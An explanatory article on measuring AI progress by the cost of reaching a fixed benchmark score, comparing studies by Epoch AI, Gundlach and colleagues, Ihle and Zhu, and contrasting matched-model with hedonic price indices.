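# Cost per unit of capability as a measure of AI progress

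## What does cost per unit of capability measure?

Cost per unit of capability measures progress in artificial intelligence by what it costs to obtain a given level of performance. The more familiar approach tracks how much the best available system can do, and the two can give very different impressions of the same year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) defines its version of the measure as the cost for an AI to reach a particular score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare systems. Most of the evidence concerns language models that companies sell over the internet at posted prices, so the definitions begin with how those prices work.

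### From tokens to tasks

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually a few letters or a short word each, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A developer trains the model once, using large amounts of data to set its internal parameters. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it takes computing time at every use. Companies charge for inference by the token and quote prices per million tokens. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) puts the average word at one or two tokens, so a million tokens is between half a million and a million words.

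A model usually has several prices. The text a customer sends in (input) costs less per token than the text the model writes (output), and input that the provider has already processed and stored (cached input) costs even less. The bill therefore depends heavily on the mix of the three. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the spending of a coding agent, a model that uses tools to work through a programming task in many steps, at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. Output made up about 3% of the tokens but at least half of the cost.

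Any single "price per token" is a weighted average of the input and output prices, and the analyst picks the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, counts three input tokens for every output token. Appenzeller takes the plain average of the two prices. If a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Epoch AI's method gives $3.25 per million tokens and Appenzeller's gives $5.50.

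Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. Cost per task accounts for this by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens used. The correction is largest for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. If such a model costs half as much per token as an older one but writes twenty times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its comparison of token prices for this reason. It checked six trends among the remaining models and found that cost per evaluation had fallen at broadly similar rates to price per token, though in the case with the widest gap the two rates were 200x and 400x a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses task-level costs throughout. It multiplies the number of tokens of each kind that a model used on a benchmark by the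 matching prices to get the cost of running the whole test.

### Paying for failures

Cost per task charges the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that charges for the failures too. Let C be the expected cost of one attempt at a problem and R the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a buyer needs 1/R of them on average to get one success, so

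cost per success = C / R.

If each attempt costs $0.50 and a quarter of attempts succeed, the cost per success is $2.00. If the success rate R is zero, the cost is infinite, because no amount of money buys a solution from that model. Erol and colleagues then take the lowest cost among all available models and a human expert's fee.

Evaluators often compute the figure from totals. *SkillJuror* (2026) divides all spending under a given condition, including failed attempts, by the number of passes. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, adds the cost of a person reviewing each result, which stays at about 28 cents per image (20 seconds at $50 an hour) even if the model gets cheaper.

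The formula holds for one problem with a fixed probability of success, but not for a set of problems of mixed difficulty. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows this with a small example. Half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9, half have 0.1, and every attempt costs c. One attempt at each task completes half of them, at 2c per completion. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt at each raises the share completed only to 59%, and the cost per completion rises to about 2.5c. Retrying until every task is done would cost about 5.6c per task (the average of c/0.9 and c/0.1), nearly three times the 2c obtained by dividing c by the average success rate.

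Huang also replayed recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 software tasks. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. Each additional completion from the fourth attempt cost about $10. These results depend on having a way to check immediately whether an attempt has succeeded, which many kinds of work lack.

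### Three readings of one table

Suppose a table lists models with their dates, their scores on one benchmark and their cost per task. The figures here are invented.

| Year | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A | 60% | $1.00 |
| 2026 | B | 60% | $0.10 |
| 2026 | C | 70% | $1.00 |
| 2026 | D | 80% | $4.00 |

The fixed-capability cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a stated level of performance. For a score of 60%, it fell tenfold, from $1.00 to $0.10.

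If the budget is fixed at $1.00 a task, the score rises from 60% to 70%. A buyer who ignores cost and always takes the best model sees the score rise from 60% to 80%. That best score is the capability ceiling, and the cost of working at it has risen fourfold.

In this one year, AI became both ten times cheaper and four times more expensive, depending on which models are compared. B, C and D are all on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no other model beats any of them on both score and cost. A is no longer on it. Someone who kept to the 2025 budget could get only half of the 20-point rise in the top score.

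Gundlach and colleagues take all three measurements from a single dataset, and their results follow the same pattern as the toy table. The price of a given score fell, scores at a fixed price rose more slowly than the record score, and the best models became more expensive to run. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, scores at a fixed price rose about half as fast as the record.

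Much reporting on AI covers only the highest capability reached, without its cost. For example, Epoch AI (2026) reports that its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024. Another approach is to fix a score and track the cost of reaching it. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold.

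Erol and colleagues point out that, under the fixed-score reading, the minimum cost over a growing set of models can only stay level or fall. It could rise only if providers raised their prices or withdrew old models. Some decline is therefore expected, and only its speed is informative.

### Why capability has no unit

Unlike kilowatt-hours of electricity, benchmark scores are not interchangeable and cannot be added together, although the phrase "cost per unit" suggests that they can. For example, two models that each score 40% do not add up to one that scores 80%.

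Dividing dollars by the score gives odd results. In the toy table, B costs 0.17 cents per percentage point and D costs 5 cents, which makes D about thirty times worse value. But D is the only one of the four models that scores high enough for a job that needs 80%. A program that guesses at random on a test with four options per question would score about 25% for almost no money, so by this measure it would be the best value of all.

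This is the same calculation as cost per success, since a benchmark score is an average success rate. The result is a sensible price per correct answer if every correct answer is worth the same to the buyer. It fails as a price of capability because the questions that D gets right and B gets wrong are mostly the hard ones, and B might not get them right in a hundred tries.

Percentage points also differ in how much improvement they represent. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. Gundlach and colleagues handle this by converting each score Y to its logit, ln(Y / (1 − Y)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, the step from 98% to 99% is worth 0.70 and the step from 50% to 51% only 0.04. The conversion helps in a regression, but dollars per logit is no more meaningful than dollars per degree Celsius, because a score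 of 50% has a logit of zero and lower scores have negative logits.

Pooling many benchmarks does not supply a unit either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fits one capability scale to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to build a market-wide price index, and has to fix the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of GPQA Diamond to zero. Estimates of how much better one model is than another can also depend on which benchmarks are included, even when the ranking barely changes. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but under two of three statistical treatments, the part of the price decline that came from rising capability shrank by about half.

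In practice, "per unit of capability" means "at a stated score on a stated benchmark", but sources can differ on the score. Roodman and Bye give the GPQA Diamond threshold in their example as 75%, whereas Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports the threshold in the same research as 81.25%. A correction for guessing would reconcile the two figures. Guessing among four options earns 25% on average, and 81.25% is three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%.

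A benchmark score is a proxy for usefulness. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its Capabilities Index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

### Converting between rates

Authors quote the speed of decline in several forms. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives it as about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, meaning that the cost falls to one thirteenth over the year. A 47% fall leaves 0.53 of the price, so after four quarters 0.53⁴, or about 0.079, remains, which is a 12.7x fall. The difference from 13x is due to rounding, since a fall of 47.3% a quarter would give 13x almost exactly. This is equivalent to a fall of 92% a year, with the price halving in a little under three and a half months.

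The third form is the log rate, the natural logarithm of the annual factor, which is about 2.6 for a factor of 13. Log rates are the right form for comparing speeds because a steady decline lowers the logarithm of the price by the same amount each year. For example, Roodman and Bye state that AI is getting cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries did. Dividing the annual factor of 13 by 18 gives 0.72, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive. Dividing the log rate by 18 gives 0.14, a fall of about 13% a year, which agrees with the roughly hundredfold drop in battery prices between 1991 and 2024 that Tom's Hardware cites from Epoch's chart.

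The same conversion is useful for single examples. A 725-fold fall in 18 months is a log rate of about 4.4 per year, or about 80x a year. The average from the same research group is 13x a year, so the rate for one pair of models can be far from the trend.

### The early figures

Appenzeller's post of November 2024 was an early attempt at a fixed-score price series. He wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies and so has an interest in the conclusion. For each month he looked for the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark. In November 2021 only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small Llama model qualified at $0.06. The price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or 10x a year, a trend he called "LLMflation". At a threshold of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price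 had fallen by a factor of 62, or about 12x a year.

He searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and he warned that developers can train on the MMLU questions, deliberately or not. His prices are per token, and he didn't count the tokens used. The post also briefly gives the ceiling reading, noting that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its leading model at the time, the same as for GPT-3 at launch.

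A second early figure comes from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) puts the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, defined as a score of 64.8 on MMLU, at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. It describes this as a more than 280-fold reduction in approximately 18 months, but the two dates are about 22 months apart. The error roughly doubles the implied annual reduction, from about 22x over 22 months to about 43x over 18 months.

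Epoch AI's table also lists both prices. It shows that the 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, scored 75 on MMLU, so the buyer got a better model than GPT-3.5 for seven cents. It also shows that the price had already dropped from $20 to $2 by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. Moving the start of the comparison to that date, a little over three months later, lowers the annual factor from 22x to about 8x.

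## How fast is the cost of a fixed benchmark score falling?

A rate calculated from two prices depends on which dates are chosen. The threshold method reduces this problem by using all the price drops in between. The analyst chooses a benchmark and a score, then finds the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date. This lowest price drops each time a new model undercuts the last. The analyst then fits an exponential curve to the prices, which is equivalent to fitting a straight line to their logarithms. The slope of that line is the log rate, which can be converted into an annual factor.

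The method leaves plenty of room for choice, and estimates for overlapping years run from less than 2x a year to 900x.

### Token prices at a fixed score

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, applied the method to six benchmarks. This is the Epoch AI comparison of token prices that left out reasoning models. Its thresholds are the scores of well-known models, such as the 33% that the first version of GPT-4 got on GPQA Diamond. The following models each set a new lowest price for that score:

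| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

From the first model to the last, the price fell by a factor of about 310 over 21 months, or 27x a year. Cottier and colleagues report 40x a year because their fitted curve starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. Neither rate describes the path very well, since the price fell from $6.00 to $0.13 between 26 February and 10 May 2024, then by only one more cent over the next seven months.

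Across all benchmarks and thresholds, the rates of decline range from 9x to 900x a year. The series closest to 900x is again on GPQA Diamond, at the 53% that GPT-4o scored in May 2024. It has only four models over seven months, so a single cheap model (Phi 4, at 12 cents against GPT-4o's $7.50) could produce a very high annual rate. One of the slowest series, at about 9x, is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU and has six models over 19 months. Cottier and colleagues note that the fastest declines came in the last year of their data and may not persist.

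Token prices became a worse guide to spending once reasoning models arrived, a difficulty Cottier describes in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. On many tasks, these models are more accurate when they reason for longer, which uses more tokens. The same model can therefore have different costs and scores at the same price per token, so its token price can't be matched to a score unless the number of tokens is also known. Gundlach and colleagues had to enter Claude 3.7 in their data several times, once for each level of reasoning effort.

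### The cost of running the whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues use both prices and token counts. They took prices from the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, using copies the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model and date, they used the lowest price any provider charged. The token counts come from Epoch AI's records of its own runs of three benchmarks: a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. When a model's price changed, they added a new data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models.

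They also replace the single threshold with a regression that uses every score at once:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is the date in years. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at any one time, and β₂ measures how the cost of a given score changes each year. That cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3x annual fall. The main version of the regression excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a cost-conscious buyer would ignore it.

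| Benchmark | Annual factor | 90% interval | Points used | Annual factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 | 3.8x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | 13 | 1.6x |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose. The 13 points on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with the cost changing each year by anything from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall, and Gundlach and colleagues say they cannot rule out that there was no progress. Even the narrower intervals may be too narrow, because the regression treats the errors as independent even though several points can come from the same model.

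The decline is slower in the last column, which includes the beaten models. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the developers of those models had goals other than a cheap score on these three tests, such as fast responses.

They offer three reasons for finding a much slower decline than Cottier and colleagues. They count the cost of all the tokens used, and recent models use more. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss any unusually fast decline in the first years of the market. They also have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

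The first reason is sound for reasoning models, but it would not have changed the earlier result much, because Epoch AI found that token prices and evaluation costs fell at similar rates among the models it included. The second reason fits poorly with Cottier and colleagues' remark that their fastest declines were their most recent, since many of those declines would then fall within the later study's window. The third is the most convincing, because a figure near 900x can rest on four models. Erol and colleagues also found that cost per success fell at very different rates on different benchmarks, by 24.5x a year on one mathematics test and 3.2x on another.

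The estimates disagree partly because cost falls at different rates for different scores. Gundlach and colleagues fitted separate trends to bands of GPQA Diamond scores and found that cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x a year in the lowest. GPT-4's score of 33% is at the low end, and in the table above the price of reaching it hardly changed after May 2024. The 40x rate for that score comes almost entirely from earlier price cuts.

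But models reached the highest scores most recently, so it is hard to tell from the bands alone whether a score gets cheaper quickly because it is high or because it is new.

### Five benchmarks and smaller token budgets

In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI examine how fast the cost of a fixed benchmark score is falling. It is the full study behind the summary by Roodman and Bye. They use five benchmarks, all with data beginning in 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists them as the mock AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles.

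A benchmark run normally gives one score and one cost per model. Using that cost for lower scores overstates how much they cost, because a buyer who needs only 60% may not need the model's full token budget. Emberson and Roodman therefore simulate smaller token budgets to reconstruct each model's curve of score against cost.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with no limit on output length, and 70 of those answers took fewer than 2,000 tokens each. With a cap of 2,000 tokens per answer, it would score about 70% at a much lower cost. This simulation is an approximation, since a model told about the cap might work differently, but it allows an expensive model to be compared with cheaper ones at scores well below its best. The frontier at a given date is the lower edge of all the curves, so it shows the cheapest known way to reach each score.

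The average fall was 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, but the rates were quite different across benchmarks. The frontier cost fell fastest in mathematics, at 50–52% a quarter (16–19x a year), and slowest on the two game benchmarks, at 39–43% (7–10x a year).

Some of the series are far from a smooth exponential. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An estimate made a few months earlier would have shown a much slower decline on that benchmark.

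### New scores get cheaper faster

Emberson and Roodman find that the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Right after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls by 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. Roodman and Bye describe the second rate as half as fast as the first. Measured in natural logs, the rate drops from about 4.3 a year to 1.5, which is a little over a third as fast. Pplware reports that the pattern holds for three of the five benchmarks. The two percentages are averages over all five.

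If the log rate declines linearly between the two values, a newly reached score becomes about 37 times cheaper in its first year and about 9 times cheaper in its second. Over the two years, the cost falls roughly 350-fold, compared with 169-fold at a constant 13x a year. Waiting a year therefore saves a buyer much more on a new capability than on an old one.

This makes it more likely that the gap between score bands in the regression by Gundlach and colleagues is related to how long ago models first reached each band. Models were only beginning to reach the top band during their study, and many had passed the bottom band long before.

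Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can charge a premium for it until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation. If it is right, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit, and the cost of producing the answers is falling more slowly than the price. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also makes this point.

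### The 725-fold example

The study's best-known figure is a 725-fold fall in the cost per question of reaching a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna. Pplware confirms that the 75% threshold is adjusted for guessing and equals 81.25% correct answers. The rounded prices of $0.30 and $0.0004 a question give a factor of 750, so the reported 725 presumably comes from unrounded prices.

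The starting point is somewhat unclear because Roodman and Bye call the first model o3 but date its release to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model. The full o3 followed in April. If they mean o3-mini, the period of just under 18 months is correct and the annual factor stays at about 80x. If they mean the full o3, the same fall took about 15 months and the annual factor is between 170x and 200x.

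Either way, the cost fell unusually fast, even for a new level of performance. On the average path described above, the cost of a score would have fallen by a factor of about 140 after 18 months.

### Comparison with other technologies

Emberson and Roodman compare their result with long price series for four other technologies. Pplware reports the annual factors below, and the halving times are calculated from them.

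| Technology | Period | Annual factor | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential electricity (US) | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 14 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 4.7 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 20 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 14 months |
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | from 2023 | 13x | 3.2 months |

On a log scale, AI is getting cheaper about four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as batteries, and 54 times as fast as electricity.

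Correcting small measurement errors would not close these gaps, but the comparison favours AI in several ways. The other series average over decades, including slow stretches, while the AI series covers about three years near the start of a market. A stricter test would compare the fastest three years of each technology. Roodman and Bye do say that the pace goes back to the release of GPT-3 in November 2021, based on what they call coarser evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, the figures before 2023 are extrapolated from the later trend and outside research.

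The products also differ. A kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy in 1973 as in 1892, and its price is what households paid. The AI price is that of the cheapest model for one test at one moment, and few customers may be using that model. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge comparing a changing mix of services with market prices for more uniform goods. A closer equivalent for electricity would be the lowest tariff anywhere in the country, for a customer who could change supplier every week.

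### Training to the test

Developers can train models on questions that resemble a popular benchmark, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". A small, cheap model might then score higher than its general ability justifies, and the price of reaching a given score would fall faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Mystery Game Puzzles offers a partial check on whether training to the test exaggerates the decline, because Epoch AI keeps the game secret and developers cannot easily prepare for it. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a fixed score on this benchmark falls 44% a quarter, or about 10x a year (the range for games in the summary by Roodman and Bye ends at 43%). In log terms, the 44% rate is about nine tenths of the average for all five benchmarks, so the correction would be small even if training to the test explained the entire gap.

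The secret game must be near the top of the range for games, which would put the well-known Chess Puzzles at the bottom, at about 39%. Training to the test should instead put Chess Puzzles above the secret game. This makes it hard to argue that most of the fall is an illusion, but a comparison of only two games is weak evidence and has little bearing on mathematics, where practice material is plentiful and the measured decline is fastest.

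### Two very different results for coding

Emberson and Roodman also looked at SWE-bench Verified, which is not one of their five main benchmarks, and found that the cost fell much more slowly, by 27.5% a quarter. At that rate, it falls about 3.6x a year and halves every six and a half months. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 4.7x is similar, but its interval is too wide for it to be strong confirmation.

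Ihle (2025), in *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, found a far faster decline on two other coding tests. His main source is one of these, WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it in response to feedback. He ran old and new models on it and recorded the cheapest way to reach each score from 5% to 55%, in five-point steps. He then divided each cost by the cost when a model first reached that score, and fitted one line to all the series.

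The result depends on how he fits the line. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the errors in cost, gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or a fall of about 33x a year. Minimising the errors in time gives 1.67 months (about 146x a year), and a compromise between the two gives his headline figure of 1.99 months (about 65x a year). On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with little more than a year of history, the same three methods give halving times of 2.43, 1.03 and 1.41 months. These amount to annual falls of between about 31x and 3,200x, a range so wide that the second dataset adds little beyond the fact that costs fell quickly.

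Even the WeirdML rate is faster than the longer-term declines in the same data. A cost that halves every two months falls about 4,000-fold in two years, whereas Ihle reports that costs often fell by more than 100x over that period. In his example, matching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task with the original June 2023 model and $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B in 2025, a drop of about 430x, or 21x a year.

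A likely reason is that many of the score levels were new. For a level that models first reached in 2025, the data cover only the first few months, when costs fall fastest. Emberson and Roodman's rate for newly reached scores, 66% a quarter, equals a halving time of 1.9 months, almost the same as Ihle's headline figure. Ihle also warns that his series are hardly independent, since the same few model releases lower the cost of many scores, and that the order in which two models come out can change the slope.

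The cost of a fixed score on SWE-bench Verified may be falling so slowly because of the benchmark's tasks, since its age is not an obvious explanation. WeirdML and Aider Polyglot consist of small, self-contained problems that a cheap model can sometimes solve in a few calls. Fixing a problem in a large software project requires reading a lot of existing code and keeping track of it over many steps. Gundlach and colleagues found that rereading stored input accounts for a significant part of the cost. Cheap models may also fail more often on these longer tasks.

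If this explanation is right, it affects how widely the 13x figure applies. SWE-bench Verified resembles paid work more closely than a multiple-choice exam or a chess puzzle, and the cost of a fixed score on it has fallen at half the average log rate of the five main benchmarks.

### How the average is taken

Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond alone falls by 43% to 58% a quarter, depending on how they average the declines. This is a fall of about 9.5x to 32x a year, using the same models and questions.

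The average rate of decline depends on how the data are weighted. Suppose, for example, that the cost of one score has fallen 30% a quarter for twelve quarters, and the cost of a newer score has fallen 70% a quarter for two. If both scores count equally, averaging their log rates gives a decline of 54% a quarter. If every quarter of data counts equally, the older score has six times the weight and the same method gives 38%. Both averages are valid, but the first describes a typical level of performance and the second describes a typical quarter of price history.

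The low end of the range for GPQA Diamond overlaps with Gundlach and colleagues' interval, which reaches 11.5x, but their central estimate of 5.3x is well below that range. Their data stop in November 2025, before GPT-5.6 Luna, and they had no simulated budgets. According to Pplware, Emberson and Roodman consider it indisputable that prices have fallen very fast, but warn against reading their numbers as exact. For science questions, roughly 5x to 30x a year seems a fair summary of the two studies.

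### The customer who always switches

All of these estimates assume a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. In the GPT-4 example at the start of this section, that customer would have switched models five times in 21 months and bought from five developers. Each switch requires some testing, because a model that matches the old one on GPQA Diamond may be worse at the customer's own tasks.

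Switching models less often costs more but doesn't change how fast costs fall in the long run. If prices fall steadily by a factor of 13 a year, a company that picks the cheapest model each January and keeps it through December pays about 2.8 times as much over the year as one that switches continuously. Its bill for the same work still falls by a factor of 13 each year.

Developers rarely cut the price of a proprietary model after release and usually launch a cheaper one instead. Gundlach and colleagues found only one exception in their data, so a customer who kept the same proprietary model would almost certainly have seen no fall in its token price.

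## Why do market-wide price indices find a slower fall?

Official price statistics would show roughly the AI price changes faced by a customer who never switches models, because statistical offices normally follow the same products from month to month and average the changes in their prices. This is called a matched-model index, and according to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method to measure software prices for the consumer price index.

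Following the same products keeps changes in quality out of the comparison, but it is inaccurate when quality improves through new products. A new model has no price for the month before its launch, so it enters the index only in its second month. From then on, only changes in its own price count. If it was better value than existing models at launch, the index never includes that gain.

### Three models at ten dollars

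In an invented example, a market gets one new model a year, priced at $10 per million tokens, while older models stay on sale and get 20 cents cheaper every year. Each new model is one step higher on a capability scale than the last, and elsewhere in the market one step normally doubles the price.

| Year | A (step 0) | B (step 1) | C (step 2) | Matched-model index | Hedonic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
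| 2024 | $10.00 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | $9.80 | $10.00 | – | 98 | 70 |
| 2026 | $9.60 | $9.80 | $10.00 | 96 | 49 |

After two years, the matched-model index is down only 4%, because it includes the small price cuts on A and B but does not yet include C. The hedonic index, which uses regression to hold quality constant, is down 51%. The average model on sale in 2026 costs $9.80 and is one step better than A. At 2024 prices, a model of that quality would have cost $20, and $9.80 is 49% of that.

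Individual buyers may save much more or much less. Someone who needs only A's level of quality pays $9.60 instead of $10.00, because nobody has launched a cheaper model at that level. Someone who wants C pays $10 for what would have cost $40 in 2024.

Hedonic indices are prominent in several countries' price statistics for computers and communications equipment, and are also used for housing (Triplett, 2004, *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes*). The closest precedent for AI is the microprocessor. Zhu cites work by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who found that a matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once the list prices of existing chips stopped changing much.

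### One capability scale for 782 models

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, applied both kinds of index to the same panel of AI prices, which has 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most of the prices come from archived web pages, and many of these appeared only in the pages' underlying data, not in the visible text. The panel covers only text and code and excludes discounts. About 500 of the models have both a price and enough benchmark scores to enter the hedonic index.

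No single benchmark covers all of these models, so Zhu estimates one capability number, θ, for each model from all its scores together:

logit(score) = a · (θ − d) + error

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. GPQA Diamond sets the scale, with a = 1 and d = 0. A model with θ = 0 should therefore score about 50% on it, and a model with θ = 1 about 73%.

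A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, so Zhu connects the two periods with ten "anchor" benchmarks, each with at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after. Zhu estimates the difficulty and sharpness of these ten first, then holds those values fixed while estimating everything else, so any defect in the anchors affects the whole scale.

The hedonic regression then relates each list price p to capability and to the month:

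log p = α + βθ + δ + error

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability among models in the same month. The month effect δ, which has a separate value for each month, measures how far prices have moved at a given capability. If δ falls by 0.51 over a year, a model with the same capability θ costs e^(−0.51), or 60%, of what it would have cost a year earlier.

This avoids the need for a unit of capability. Doubling every θ would halve β and leave the month effects unchanged, and moving the zero point would change only α. But the month effects still depend on the relative distances between models and on any drift in the scale over time.

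Zhu re-estimates the regression in overlapping 13-month windows because the price premium for capability has been shrinking. Treating each capability estimate θ as exact, Zhu finds that one standard deviation of extra capability multiplied the price by about 3.5 in the earliest window and by 1.9 in the last.

### A fall of 40% a year, in steps

From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The matched-model indices fell about 7% a year. By Zhu's central estimate, they missed 86% of the decline, measured in log rates (0.07 a year compared with 0.51).

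The average list price rose over the period by 0.07 a year in logs. Better models at similar prices contributed a fall of 0.58, which leaves the net fall of 0.51. In the invented market above, nearly all of the decline also comes from changes in what $10 buys.

Half of the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025. The largest single contributor was DeepSeek-R1 in February and GPT-5 nano in September. In the three months with the largest movements, models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, but the interval, from −0.19 to +0.28, is too wide to establish that the decline has ended.

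With so few steps, the rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. Starting one month later, after the February launches, lowers it to 0.43.

Ending the period one month later has a larger effect, and it explains why the paper's headline figure changed. In the August 2026 version, Zhu reported a rate of 0.73 for a period that ran to August. That was the only month with prices from live web pages, and only 9 of July's 295 listings were among August's 242. The hedonic index fell by about a third that month, but the median change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both months.

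The November revision therefore ends the series in July. Zhu made this choice after seeing the August figure, overriding a rule set in advance, and discloses this in the paper. The zero median change is a good reason for the decision.

The rate also depends on how the analyst treats uncertainty in θ. Errors in an explanatory variable usually flatten the slope of a regression, and a smaller β means a smaller adjustment for new models' capability. Zhu's pre-registered method draws 20 plausible values of θ for each model from its benchmark scores. Because the draws don't take prices into account, they weaken the link between price and capability and reduce β to about 0.6 times its value when each θ is treated as exact. Treating each θ as exact gives a rate of 0.89 a year, and regression calibration, a standard correction for measurement error, gives 0.75. Zhu does not claim to know which of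 the three methods is correct.

### What suspect benchmarks do to the index

Training to the test can distort the capability scale as well. Zhu looked for signs of this by comparing models from different years that had the same estimated capability. If the newer models do systematically better or worse on one benchmark, that benchmark is not measuring the same thing in older and newer models.

The test could run on nine of the ten anchors, and it flagged six: GPQA Diamond, MMLU and four older tests of common sense, school science and school mathematics. Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without them. The ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the measured price decline was much smaller:

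| Treatment of uncertainty in θ | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plausible values (pre-registered) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Each θ treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

All figures are log rates of decline per year. In two of the three rows, the rate of decline shrinks by more than half. Without the six benchmarks, only the last row has a 95% interval that excludes zero.

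An almost identical ranking can produce such a different index because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. When the regression treats each θ as exact and uses all ten anchors, one standard deviation of capability multiplies the price by about 2.7. Without the six, it multiplies the price by only 1.6. Average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations on either scale, but on the second scale that gain corresponds to a much smaller increase in price.

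The invented market shows the same effect. If one step of capability raised the price by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2, the hedonic index for 2026 would be 69 instead of 49, even though C would still rank above B and B above A.

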